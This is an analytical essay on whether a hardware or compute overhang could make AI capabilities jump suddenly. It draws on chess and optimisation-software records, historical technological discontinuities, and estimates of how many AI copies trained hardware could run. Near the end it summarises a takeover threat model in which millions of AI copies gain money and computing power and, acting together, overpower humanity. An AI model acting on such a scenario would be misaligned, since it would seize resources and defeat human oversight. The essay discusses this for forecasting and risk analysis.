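Muehlhauser and Salamon's 2012 survey puts Deep Blue at about 1.5 trillion instructions per second. Deep Junior, which drew a match with Kasparov in 2003, used about 0.015 trillion, a hundredfold reduction in six years. The Deep Blue figure is only a conversion, since much of the machine's power came from 480 chips that could only do chess. Moravec estimated that an ordinary computer would need twice that speed to do the same work.

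In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) asked how old a computer could be and still play at Kasparov's level with modern software. He had Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, play 10,000 simulated matches against older programs and slowed-down versions of itself. He slowed it by limiting how many positions it could examine in a game, then used old benchmark results to match each limit to a computer of the corresponding speed.

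Stockfish reached Kasparov's rating of 2850 at 68 million instructions per second, and a 1994 Intel 486 could run about 70 million. An ordinary desktop PC therefore had enough computing power to match Kasparov three years before Deep Blue beat him, if anybody had known how to write the program. Hippke's 2021 follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, put Stockfish's rating at around 3,000 on a 1997 desktop PC.

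Hippke never ran Stockfish on a real 486, and he gave the slowed-down versions as much memory as the fast ones, which may be unrealistic for old machines. He thinks his computing estimates are off by less than 50%, which is small compared with the gap of 100 to 1,000 times between Stockfish and the ordinary programs of the period. The gap against Deep Blue would be larger still, at about 22,000 times (1.5 trillion divided by 68 million), but those two numbers come from different conversions, so the ratio is not very reliable.

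The saving also has limits. The gap shrinks on 386-era computers because such slow machines can't do much with any algorithm. Chess programs that use neural networks adapt worse to old hardware than Stockfish does, and some are too big to run on it at all. Hippke points out that if AGI depends on newer kinds of chip, older computers won't add to the overhang.

A more dramatic example comes from factory planning. *Designing a Digital Future*, a 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, cites the German mathematician Martin Grötschel on a production-planning problem that required linear programming, a method for finding the cheapest plan that satisfies a list of constraints. Grötschel said that solving the problem would have taken 82 years with the computers and algorithms of 1988 but took about a minute in 2003, which is 43 million times faster. He credited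 faster computers with a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms with about 43,000. People have since repeated the claim as a general truth about software, but a contributor to the online question-and-answer page *Does progress in algorithms beat progress in hardware* points out that the council offered it as "just one example".

The experiment behind it seems to be one by Robert Bixby, a mathematician who has spent his career writing this kind of software. *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2015) describes running the 1988 version of a program called CPLEX on a 2-gigahertz Pentium 4 in 2002, which took 29.8 days. On the same computer, the 1997 version took an hour and a half, and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds, about 43,500 times faster than the 1988 version. Because the computer stayed the same, Bixby measured the gain from algorithms directly.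 The 82 years seems to have been calculated from the 29.8 days, which multiplied by 1,000 comes to just under 82 years.

The choice of problem also made the improvement look unusually large. It had 401,640 constraints, and in the mid-1980s people regarded an airline's problem with 4,420 as unsolvable. Nobody in 1988 would have designed a program for a problem ninety times larger.

But Bixby found a similar gain in a much broader test. He tried 1,852 real problems in mixed-integer programming, a harder relative of linear programming in which some answers must be whole numbers. CPLEX became 29,530 times faster between its 1991 and 2007 versions. With later software from his own company, Gurobi, the total speedup since 1991 passed a millionfold by 2015, or about 1.8-fold a year. So the planning result isn't unusual within its field, but it may not carry over to AI. Ho and colleagues measured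 gains of similar size in language models, but Gundlach and colleagues traced much of those gains to methods that help only at large scale.

These records offer support to both sides. Supporters of the overhang argument can say that desktop computers in 1994 were already powerful enough for champion-level chess and lacked only the right program. But Deep Blue, the program that first beat the champion, needed a supercomputer, and it took years of later work on software before desktop computers were good enough. If human-level AI follows the same course, its first working design will use much more hardware than later designs need.

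An inefficient first design could use up a very large hardware surplus. A project with 100,000 H100s could run 100,000 copies of a design that matched Carlsmith's central estimate. It could run only four or five copies if the first design were as inefficient relative to that estimate as Deep Blue was relative to Stockfish, and only two if it were as inefficient as the 1988 planning software.

### Leaving money on the table

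*Critique of Superintelligence*, a 2018 series on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to Bostrom's overhang along these lines. It argues that developers use the most hardware they can afford, and that their prototypes are inefficient because the effort goes into making something work at all. It adds that developers have a financial incentive to use any spare computing power that would make a system more capable or more profitable.

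Competition strengthens this argument. Suppose bigger systems are generally smarter, and several companies each build the biggest one they can. The company with the most hardware will probably reach human level first, and it will do so as soon as it has just enough hardware. If a hundredth of those chips had been enough, a poorer company could have built the system, or the same company could have built it a few years earlier.

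In 2023, Byrnes considered the objection that the first human-level AIs will "just barely run on the biggest compute cluster available". He replied that people experiment far more on small clusters than on giant ones. If somebody discovers a learning algorithm that improves much faster with computation than current ones do, it could easily be a startup or a university group. They would probably try to reach human level with the machines they already had before adapting the algorithm to a giant cluster and persuading investors to pay for one.

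Barnett's catalogue gives this some support, since many of the improvements it lists took little computation to find. But discovering an algorithm on a small cluster is different from reaching human level on one. Researchers invented the transformer using eight chips, but the systems that made it famous needed thousands.

If Byrnes is right about who makes the discovery, the objection mostly fails, even when the prototype is inefficient. Suppose a university group's first system uses all eight of its chips. The overhang factor on the group's own machines is one, but a 100,000-chip cluster could run 12,500 copies. The group did not pass up a chance to use that cluster, because it never had access to it. Getting access would probably not take long. In 2023, anybody could rent eight connected A100s, then a common data-centre chip, for under $10 an hour, and Byrnes notes that AIs as capable as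 John von Neumann would transform the world at that price.

The objection is stronger for a rich company, but the overhang factor stays near one only if the first system needs a lot of compute to run as well as to train. That could happen, because longer thinking improves today's models, and a company in a race has good reason to use more compute at run time for a small gain in ability. The first AI to do a scientist's job might need a whole data centre to think through each step, and would still be worth announcing.

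### When the surplus would open

If the first system needs a lot of hardware to run, the surplus would only come later, because engineers would immediately start reducing the amount needed. The faster they reduce it, the sooner there would be enough hardware to run many copies.

The older examples give fairly similar rates, with savings of about 2.2-fold a year from Deep Blue to Deep Junior and about twofold a year on Bixby's planning problem. Forethought's doubling times for language models imply higher rates of about 2.8-fold a year for training, up to eightfold for running (partly because of cheaper hardware) and fourfold for its compromise between the two.

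The table assumes that the first system needs every chip its makers have and that they buy no more. It shows how many copies they could run later.

| Time after the first system | Twofold gain a year | Fourfold | Eightfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 1 year | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 years | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| 3 years | 8 | 64 | 512 |

New chips would speed this up. If the makers' computing power also grew 2.5-fold a year, as sales of AI computing power have, they could run 1,000 copies after three years with a fourfold yearly gain in efficiency, or after a little over two years with an eightfold gain. That would be very fast growth for a workforce, but it is slow compared with the hours or days in the usual overhang scenario, and governments would have warning.

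Steady averages may be a poor guide to the first few months, however. According to Bixby, commercial programs for whole-number problems relied on much the same basic method from 1975 to 1998, even though mathematicians had been publishing better techniques since the 1950s. When programmers added those techniques to CPLEX in 1998, its speed jumped. A new AI design might have a similar backlog of unused techniques. Byrnes expects one for brain-like AI, where some 100,000 neuroscience papers would suddenly become useful to engineers who understood the basic algorithm. In a note added in July 2026, he also warns against projecting language models' long run of efficiency gains onto such a system, because he thinks those gains come from the models' reliance on huge amounts of data and computation.

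The fastest way to reduce the hardware needed would be to find that most of the first design is unnecessary. Byrnes gives the example of attention, the central mechanism of the transformer. Researchers were already using attention before 2017, alongside other components that turned out not to matter. If the first human-level AI has similar unneeded components, somebody might discover that a small part of the design performs nearly as well as the whole. A data centre that could run only one copy could then run thousands a month later. Byrnes thinks somebody would probably find such a simplification within three years of the design becoming widely known.

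## Would spare hardware produce a jump by itself?

Suppose the first working design takes little compute to run, and its makers have enough hardware for thousands of copies. The effect of starting those copies depends on what the hardware was running before. Premise 4 is that it wasn't already running something nearly as good.

In its 2018 assessment of whether AGI would bring a discontinuity, AI Impacts argued against the idea that easy copying would cause one, which it calls the "deployment scaling" argument. It objected that the first unit of nearly every product takes most of the effort, and that software is just the extreme case because copying it doesn't require a factory. If easy copying produced discontinuities, they would therefore be very common.

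According to AI Impacts, new software doesn't cause a jump just because it can be copied widely, since there was usually a slightly worse product before it that also had many copies. A new audio player could spread across the world's computers very quickly, but on each one it would replace a player that was nearly as good. Many people would also be in no hurry to switch.

Audio players are also an example of a hardware overhang without a jump. Ordinary computers could play many songs at once long before anybody wrote this year's best player, but listening to music improved gradually because the software did.

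AI Impacts accepts that human-level software written in 2018 might have spread to a lot of hardware fast, because it would have been much better than whatever computers were then doing. But such a program would already have been a discontinuity before anyone copied it. AI Impacts concludes that the deployment scaling argument rests on a confusion, and that spare hardware can amplify a jump but can't easily start one.

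The same objection applies to the hardware that training leaves free. If last year's training run left room for 1,000 copies of a slightly weaker model, this year's 1,000 copies replace those. AI Impacts considers the "train vs. test" argument for a jump similarly weak, though it thinks it is more likely to have missed a stronger version of this one. It says a jump could still happen if developers find a design much better than usual, or if the first AGI is already very powerful compared with other ways of solving the same problems.

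A third argument, "starting high", concerns measures on which there has been no earlier progress. The first aeroplane was 40 feet wide, and nobody had built smaller ones leading up to it. AGI might similarly begin at a high level on some measure that matters to society. AI Impacts replies that if the measure mattered, some broader one would jump too. An AGI with a trait that transformed the economy would also transform people's ability to turn resources into profit, which they have been improving for a long time. AI Impacts therefore thinks an important high start is unlikely. This reply shows where a jump would show up, but the claim that one is unlikely still depends on how rarely broad measures have jumped in the past.

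### A somewhat worse system first

Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that somebody will build a slightly worse AGI before anybody builds AGI itself, because it is easier to work out how to do a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. He adds that the slightly worse AI would still transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great.

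*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, a 2020 essay, quotes his illustration that before AI can make the economy grow by 100% a year, it will be able to make it grow by, say, 50%. He thinks the gap is likely to be years, not months or decades. An economy growing by 50% a year doubles in about 20 months, so the more powerful system would arrive in a world that had already changed a great deal.

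A weaker, earlier system can use the same chips. Suppose each copy of it gets 80% as much done as a copy of the better system, and its owners have room for 10,000 copies, which they start as soon as it works. When the better system replaces it, total output rises by a quarter, even though the overhang factor is 10,000.

The 2020 essay explains why a slightly worse version of a technology usually exists first. Most technologies combine many smaller innovations and work tolerably well without some of them, so if people can do something well in a year, they can usually do it a little less well in 0.9 years. Early guns were worse than crossbows in several ways, and later improvements added up to fairly smooth progress. One exception is when few people are trying. The Wright brothers made several breakthroughs in quick succession partly because only a tiny share of the world's research effort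 was going into flight. The other exception is when nothing works until every piece is in place, as with a nuclear chain reaction.

Many people now work on AI, so a lack of effort is a poor reason to expect a jump. That reason could still apply to an approach few people are pursuing, such as the brain-like algorithm that Byrnes expects a small group to find.

Hanson made a related objection in more detail on his blog, Overcoming Bias, in response to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He argued that "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many mental tasks, and that each task uses many specialised modules. A system with broad abilities probably needs thousands of good modules, so making a much smarter system requires improving thousands of them, and no single last insight will do that. Hanson compared the idea of one project inventing superintelligence to a blacksmith in the year 1000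 forging "industry".

He also said that in nine years as an AI researcher he had never seen the choice of overall design make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices. He thought most software innovation comes from hardware becoming cheap enough to support ideas that people already have. If so, premise 1 fails as well as premise 4.

The evidence from modern AI is mixed. A single training procedure gave GPT-3 many skills, so researchers can now improve all of them at once by improving that procedure. But GPT-3's gains came mostly from scale, which fits Hanson's view that hardware leads progress. The transformer design does seem to have made a very large difference, though mainly at large scale.

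Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano as having inherited the gradualist side of the debate from Hanson, and Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* revisits and extends Hanson's old arguments. Unlike Hanson, Christiano expects AI to eventually improve itself explosively. The 2021 exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano begins with Christiano's remark that the main disagreement is about the years before superintelligent AI exists, not what will happen afterward.

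### The missing gear

Yudkowsky answers that a slightly worse version may be almost useless. In a 2008 passage that the 2020 essay quotes, he suggested that general intelligence might be like "a machine that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added". If AI is like that, nobody has a use for the spare hardware until someone finds the last idea, because a thousand copies of a program that can't do the job can't do it either. Once someone finds it, the owners can use all of that hardware at once.

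On this view, the claim that software comes last already implies a jump, because the last insight is the large discontinuity that AI Impacts says must exist for the hardware to amplify. Rob Bensinger of MIRI, also quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, asks whether the path to advanced AI consists of many small advances or a few events after which researchers "can suddenly take much better advantage of available compute".

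Whole brain emulation is the clearest candidate for a missing gear. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* notes that 99% of the work towards an emulation presumably doesn't give close to 99% of its abilities. A model that gets one important property of neurons wrong might produce only noise. Even Hanson finds a sudden gain plausible here, because emulations that almost work aren't very useful. Researchers would probably emulate smaller animal brains first, which would give some warning. But those emulations couldn't do office work, so companies would have little reason to fill their data centres with copies.

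The case for a missing gear in other kinds of AI rests heavily on evolution. Yudkowsky noted that people and chimpanzees share 95% of their DNA, yet only people have built a technological civilisation. He took this as weak evidence that general intelligence has a critical threshold. Christiano replies that evolution barely selected chimpanzees for technology, science or accumulating culture, so it isn't surprising if a few simple changes would make them much better at those things. AI developers, he argues, aim for useful abilities from the start and would find such changes one at a time. His reply greatly weakens the evolutionary evidence, but it gives no independent reason to think there is no threshold.

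AI Impacts has a further argument against a threshold producing a jump, based on what people will pay to cross one. Suppose a gun became a hundred times more useful when its bullets passed 500 metres a second. Gun makers would then spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so the first such gun would come early and be very expensive. The buyer would get a much better gun at a much higher price, so value for money would improve only slightly. Similarly, if companies could cross the threshold to human-level AI by spending more, the first such system would use most of the hardware they could buy. But they can't do this when the missing piece is an idea that extra spending doesn't bring closer.

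A large final insight would therefore be enough to produce a jump, as defenders of the overhang argument claim, but they go too far if they assume every software-limited case involves one. Software can be the last thing needed and still improve in many small steps, as it does for audio players. So premise 1 has to include the claim that only a few steps remain, or that the last one makes the others work.

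### A jump to human level and a jump beyond it

*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* (2021), part of the Modeling Transformative AI Risk project, distinguishes a jump to human-level AI from a jump beyond it and treats hardware as affecting the two differently.

If hardware is the last thing needed for human-level AI, there is a jump to human level only if a system with slightly less computing power is much less capable. If software comes last, there is a jump if the final step is a missing gear, or if so few breakthroughs remain that the last one covers much of the distance. In the model, the remaining breakthroughs are assumed to be about equally large, so the last of four would cover a quarter of the remaining distance, and the last of a hundred would cover 1%.

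Any estimate of the number left is rough. The project counts three major approaches in the history of AI so far, and perhaps ten times as many smaller breakthroughs. It calls the remaining number "few" if AI needs no more than two new approaches and nine smaller breakthroughs, but its members admit that they haven't settled what counts as a breakthrough. They also quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who named four conceptual advances still needed:

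- understanding language or common sense
- cumulative learning
- discovering hierarchy
- managing one's own mental activity

Language models have since made a lot of progress on the first through years of gradual improvement, which is some reason to doubt that each of the others must arrive in a single step.

In the model, hardware overhang could contribute to a jump beyond human level. The first human-level system might be far more capable than a person from the start. Or it might begin near human level, and a large surplus of hardware might then let its owners run more copies of it or enlarge it until it was far beyond that level. The project's members don't expect this if AI approaches human level slowly, because AI would use up the surplus on the way.

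Suppose there is enough hardware to run about 1,000 copies of a human-level system. If earlier systems become useful enough for companies to double the hardware they give to AI every six months, that hardware takes five years to grow from one machine to 1,000. If the earlier systems are useless, the whole increase can happen in the week after the breakthrough. The overhang factor for the first human-level design is the same in both cases.

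According to the project's summary, Yudkowsky expects both an intelligence explosion and a jump near human level that doesn't depend on self-improvement. Christiano expects the explosion without the jump. Hanson expects neither, although he thinks the economy would still end up doubling every few weeks or months. Someone who rejects the overhang argument can therefore still expect AI to change the world extremely fast.

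### How often technologies have jumped

If there is no special reason to expect a final insight, the best remaining guide is how often other technologies have made sudden leaps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examined 38 trends, such as the height of buildings and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. If a quantity had been growing by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, and the investigation counted this as a 95-year discontinuity.

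| Size of the jump | Trends with at least one, out of 38 | Jumps found |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years or more | 20 | 88 |
| 100 years or more | 15 | 39 |
| 10 years or more, and clearly off the earlier trend | 16 | 20 |
| 100 years or more, and clearly off the earlier trend | 12 | 14 |

The 14 jumps in the last row came from ten events, which Grace (2020) lists in *Discontinuous progress in history*: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two telegraph cables across the Atlantic, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the first intercontinental missiles and a high-temperature superconductor. The study covered two trends in AI, chess ratings and the accuracy of image recognition, and neither had a jump of ten years or more.

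The researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so their counts are a loose upper limit for technology in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities* checked a less selective list of 50 technologies and found that 12 had plausibly seen a big discontinuity. It puts the number that would pass AI Impacts' strictest test at about four, a guess that may still be too high. Four of 50 is 8%, but that counts jumps at any time in a technology's history, while the overhang argument needs one at human level.

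The chance of a jump at that point depends on whether one counts by years or by progress. Grace estimates that the largest and clearest jumps happen at an average rate of about 0.1% a year, or about 1% a decade. But each jump makes a lot of progress in very little time, and jumps of this kind account for about 14% of all the progress in an average trend. If human level is an arbitrary point on the scale of AI ability, 14% is the better estimate of the chance that AI passes it during a jump. Selection bias makes that figure too high. Still, it is well above what the "extremely low base rate" in the 2018 assessment would suggest, and Grace wrote that the finished study made discontinuities look more common than she had previously thought.

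How often jumps occur also seems to depend on what is being measured. Of the 39 jumps of a century or more, 32 were in features of products, such as the size of ships, and none were in the six trends that tracked how well a product did its main job. Nuclear weapons, for instance, were a jump of about 7,000 years of progress in energy released per unit of weight, but it isn't clear that they were a cheaper way to blow things up. The overall usefulness of AI is more like a measure of how well a product does its main job, though six trends are too few to show that jumps don't happen in measures of that kind.

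The first non-stop transatlantic flight is the closest match to the overhang argument. Ocean liners held the record for crossing the Atlantic until the end of the First World War. Aeroplanes were getting faster, but they couldn't take the record until they could fly the roughly 1,600 miles between the two sides. The first non-stop crossing, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner. Grace calculates that if the Wright brothers' 1903 machine had had the range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. The jump was larger because aeroplanes kept getting faster while they lacked the range to cross.

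Intercontinental missiles followed the same pattern. According to Grace, somebody watching the speed of rockets could have predicted the jump, because a rocket needs a very high speed to fly between continents at all. AI is harder to forecast. Forecasters can use the price of computing to estimate how large a surplus might be, but they have no measure of how close researchers are to a missing idea.

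### Printing as an overhang

*A prior for technological discontinuities* counts printing among its 12 big jumps and explains it as a hardware overhang. In this account, the Chinese had already developed printing for a script with a huge number of characters, so the technique became far more productive when Europeans applied it to an alphabet. The list's compiler later noted that this was probably wrong. European printers almost certainly had no contact with Chinese ones, and Gutenberg's most important innovation, making large quantities of metal type from a mould, had no Chinese precedent.

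Cheap paper is a better candidate for the stored-up hardware. Europeans had been making it in water-powered mills since the thirteenth century, and Gutenberg invented the press around 1439. But the record of book production doesn't show an obvious leap. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* finds five jumps of more than ten years between 600 and 1800, the last two after the press. The data points are 50 or 100 years apart, and Grace isn't surprised that such a noisy series is occasionally a century ahead of its trend. The press had a clearer effect on the growth rate. Production doubled every 104 years before the press and every 43 years after it, so it grew fivefold over a century instead of twofold.

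Printing is weak evidence on either side. The slow growth fits the gradualist view that a new method takes over from an older one, since scribes were already using the paper. But printers had to build presses, cast type and train workers before they could produce more books, whereas someone with a working AI program can copy it onto spare computers in minutes. With so few data points, a jump lasting ten or twenty years would also be easy to miss.

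### The gradual record since 2020

Since GPT-3 appeared in 2020, language models have improved in roughly the way Christiano described. Developers have spent more on each generation, and each model has replaced a somewhat worse one. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, the post that introduced Davidson's model, assumes this pattern will continue. If human-level AI comes from this process, premise 4 is false. Its developers might have enough hardware to run millions of copies, but millions of copies of its predecessor would already be at work.

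However, this record covers only one family of methods. If human-level AI needs an algorithm that nobody has found, the smooth progress of language models is little evidence of how suddenly that algorithm would start to work. Passenger liners had been getting steadily faster for about eighty years before aeroplanes first crossed the Atlantic in 1919, and that trend contained no sign of the coming flights.

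The record of steady gains from language models is still indirect evidence against a jump, because it makes them look more likely to reach human level first. Suppose somebody gives a 20% chance that a new kind of algorithm gets there first, and a 60% chance of a large jump if it does. That implies a 12% chance of a jump by this route. Each further year of steady gains is a reason to lower the 20%, but it hardly affects the 60%.

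Also, the better existing language models get, the less a new algorithm can add when it arrives. A human-level program in 2010 would have taken over computers that were mostly serving web pages and running spreadsheets. One that arrived today would replace systems that, by Anthropic's own count, already do about a quarter of the company's research and development.

But the success of language models has also led companies to buy far more hardware than would otherwise be available to a new algorithm. The chips are already in use, which is little protection against a jump, because owners can replace a weak program almost as easily as they can start a new one on an idle machine. If the new algorithm does the same work as a language model with a tenth of the computing power, owners can run ten copies in place of each old one. If it does valuable work that language models can't do, most of the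 world's AI chips become spare hardware for it.

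## Three later meanings of "compute overhang"

Companies bought those chips because larger models kept turning out better, and this changed what people meant by an overhang. In 2010 the worry was a missing idea. After OpenAI built GPT-3 by enlarging an existing design, many people thought the next big advance might need little except more computing, and began to use "overhang" for anything that would let a developer scale up quickly. The forum LessWrong groups these discussions under one tag, *Computing Overhang*, which covers Hippke's chess experiment, a post about corporate budgets and the post asking people to give up the term.

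Three of the newer meanings are common enough to need names of their own:

- A spending gap exists when the largest AI models cost far less than companies could pay for them.
- A copy surplus exists when the computers that trained a model can run a great many copies of it.
- Scaling room exists when developers could quickly make the largest training runs much larger.

### The spending gap

Andy Jones, a machine-learning researcher, wrote *Are We in an AI Overhang?* in July 2020, soon after GPT-3 appeared. He defined an overhang as a period when people have been able to build transformative AI for quite some time but haven't, because nobody has realised it is possible. When it is finally built, it is far more capable than expected. In the original argument an algorithm is missing, but Jones thought the algorithm might already exist and that companies hadn't tried making it big enough.

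Jones took an estimate of $5 million for the computing that trained GPT-3 and guessed that labour cost another $10 million. Google, Amazon and Microsoft together were spending very roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital equipment, about 20,000 times the estimated cost of GPT-3's computing. He therefore found it plausible that a company would spend $1 billion or more on a model 100 times as large, and he expected GPT-3 to prompt such projects within months.

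Besides money, he considered chip supply as a limit. Training GPT-3 over a year would have taken about $5 million worth of Nvidia's V100 chips, or 1% of what Nvidia sold to data centres in a quarter. A model 100 times as large would take a quarter's sales, so several companies trying this at once could exhaust the supply. Nvidia could increase production, but not in a few months.

The jump didn't come on that schedule. *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 post that estimates how many human-level AIs a developer could run, gives 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP for training GPT-3 and 2.1 × 10^25, or 67 times as much, for GPT-4. GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, nearly three years after GPT-3. Nine months after his post, Jones had already conceded that events had fallen well short of his fears. He still thought companies could afford far larger projects, but convincing the people who controlled the budgets had proved much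 harder than he expected.

So a large spending gap lasted for years without producing a jump. Starting copies of a finished program takes minutes, but spending 100 times as much requires managers to believe in the result, suppliers to make the chips and engineers to connect them.

Companies have since closed much of the gap. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. That is half of what Jones estimated for the research and capital budgets of all three technology giants in 2020. In 2025, OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between research and running models. If that split holds, and if final training runs take about a tenth of the research share, as Denain and Wu estimated for 2024, OpenAI will spend about $2.5 billion on final training runs in 2026, 500 times what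 it cost to train GPT-3.

The industry as a whole has little room left to increase spending. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), capital spending on AI will approach $1 trillion in 2026. That is almost 1% of world output, and it takes most of the operating profits of the large cloud companies leading the construction. Another tenfold rise would need nearly a tenth of world output. In 2020 Jones doubted that markets could invest $1 trillion in a single model, and they now invest almost that much each year in AI as a whole.

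A single model, at $2.5 billion, still costs only a quarter of 1% of this total. But companies have already spent the rest on chips, which they use to serve customers, run experiments and choose what people see on social networks. A developer that wanted to spend 100 times as much on one model would have to take chips from other users, and Epoch AI reports that chip rental prices have risen by about 30% in 2026.

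*From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, a 2026 essay, describes an earlier surplus in chip factories. Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, manufacturers were making nearly 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and they could easily switch factories to AI chips. The AI industry could therefore grow at first by redirecting production, without waiting for new factories. It can't do that again with capacity that already makes AI chips.

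### From training to running

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued in his 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI could overpower humanity without being any cleverer than people, because there could be so many copies. He assumes that the first human-level system takes 10^30 FLOP to train and 10^14 FLOP/s to run. The computation used to train it could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds (about 300 million years), or 300 million copies for a year. He compares that many copies to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and look for ways to fit more copies on the same machines.

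The 300 million copy-years are a total amount of work, so the number of copies that can run at once depends on how fast the developers did the training. If they spread the 10^30 FLOP over a year, the same machines can run about 300 million copies at once. If they finished in 100 days, they must have had more machines, enough to run over a billion copies.

The surplus exists because a model learns from far more text than any one worker handles. *Counting AGIs* quotes Tom Davidson's estimate for GPT-4, in which he assumes a model with 5 × 10^11 parameters trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, or 10^13 tokens. Training took 115 days, so the machines processed about a million tokens a second. On his figures, training takes three times as much compute per token as running the model, so the same machines could generate 3 million tokens a second. Davidson counts a person's work as 10 tokens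 a second, so the machines could run 300,000 copies of the model at human speed.

Model size has no effect on this result, because doubling the number of parameters doubles the compute needed for both training and running, so the ratio between them stays the same. The number of copies depends on how much text the model learned from, how long training took and how many tokens make up one person's work. Developers usually train larger models on more text, which raises the number of copies. Davidson supposes that each generation has ten times the parameters and ten times the data of the last. Training then takes 100 times as much compute and running takes ten times as much, so a developer with a cluster 100 times as powerful can run ten times as many copies.

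The same calculation works for a model closer to today's largest. Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP over 100 days, which falls between the projections in *Counting AGIs* for the largest training runs of 2025 and 2026. Over those 8.64 million seconds, the machines average 5.8 × 10^19 FLOP/s. If one copy needs 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, the same machines can run about 58,000 copies when training ends. The table shows how the number of copies changes with the compute each copy needs and the size of a 100-day training run.

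| Running compute per copy | After 10^26 FLOP of training | After 5 × 10^26 FLOP | After 10^30 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 1.2 million | 5.8 million | 12 billion |
| 10^14 FLOP/s | 120,000 | 580,000 | 1.2 billion |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 12,000 | 58,000 | 120 million |
| 10^16 FLOP/s | 1,200 | 5,800 | 12 million |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 120 | 580 | 1.2 million |

Carlsmith's estimate from counting spikes covers every row of the table, so the number of copies is uncertain by a factor of at least several thousand. The table also assumes that chips run a model as efficiently as they train it, which is probably a little generous.

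### How many workers the chips could be

Estimates based on tokens don't rely on a figure for the brain's computing power. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025) estimates that the roughly 480,000 H100-equivalents OpenAI was using to run models could generate about 19 trillion GPT-5 tokens a day. A person thinks at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. At that rate, OpenAI's chips could do the work of about 80 million people.

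But a token from GPT-5 may not accomplish as much as a token of human thought. On software tasks set by METR, which tests how long a task AI can complete, GPT-5 typically uses between 100,000 and a million tokens to do what takes a person an hour. At that rate, the chips could do the work of only 2.4 to 24 million people. Combining the two methods, Epoch AI gives a median of 7 million and a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Dividing the same computing power by 10^15 FLOP/s gives about 100,000 workers, about 70 times fewer than the median. Today's models evidently need much less computing power than 10^15 FLOP/s to produce text at a person's pace. They also can't do many things people do, so the estimate of 7 million applies only to tasks they can already perform.

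01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, estimates that the world's compute could support 6.8 million digital employees in early 2026, about as many as Epoch AI had estimated for one company. Much of the difference must come from how each defines a worker. The blog assumes that a worker produces 57.6 million output tokens in a 160-hour month, or 100 tokens a second, which is about 12 times the human thinking speed in Epoch AI's estimate.

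Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects more copies than most of these figures imply. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that developers can reuse the resources that trained a powerful model to run millions of instances of it, a number he says matches projected cluster sizes by about 2027. Each copy would work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, although the physical world or other software might slow it down.

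The main reason such numbers may be too high is that the first human-level AI may need to think for a long time. If developers reach human level partly by letting a model work on each problem for longer, they get there sooner and with less training compute, but each copy takes more compute to run. *Counting AGIs* considers models that need up to 10,000 times as many tokens as a person would to do the same job. If the model in the example above needed 1,000 times as much compute to run, the developer could run 58 copies instead of 58,000.

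That shortage might not last long. According to a September 2026 report summarised in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If all of that fall came from using less computation, the machines that run 58 copies would run about 750 within a year and nearly 10,000 within two. Cheaper chips and competition between sellers explain some of the fall, so the number of copies would grow more slowly.

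### A surplus without a wait

These calculations apply even if the algorithms are ready before the hardware. Developers who start as soon as they can do a 5 × 10^26 FLOP training run still finish with machines that can run 58,000 copies of the system. Shulman and Sandberg expected hardware-limited AI to arrive with little computing power to spare, which is probably wrong for systems built by training.

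Their reasoning holds if the hardware that limits AI is the hardware needed to run it, as with a hand-written program or a scanned brain. But a trained model first needs enough hardware for training, and that hardware can then run many copies unless each copy has to reason at great length.

If the algorithms do come last, the two surpluses multiply. In the earlier example, price-performance doubled every 2.5 years, so a 15-year wait gave a factor of 64. A project whose machines are 64 times as powerful as its training run required could run about 3.7 million copies instead of 58,000.

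This makes it easy to confuse the two. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, a 2024 post by the pseudonymous writer devrandom, adopts AI Impacts' definition of a hardware overhang but bases its argument only on the hardware used for training. Meta trained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on about 24,000 H100s, each of which can generate about 2,000 tokens a second. At 40 tokens a second per copy, the cluster could run 1.2 million copies. This satisfies the definition, which requires only that the hardware exists, regardless of why it was built. But it isn't evidence that researchers have been short of ideas.

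A copy surplus also doesn't imply a jump. AI Impacts made this objection to its own version of the argument in 2018, pointing out that developers would be replacing many copies of a slightly worse system. Karnofsky's conclusion doesn't depend on a jump, though. He is concerned that AIs with human-level skills could become numerous enough to defeat people if they worked together, and there would be just as many of them if the number of copies rose to 300 million gradually.

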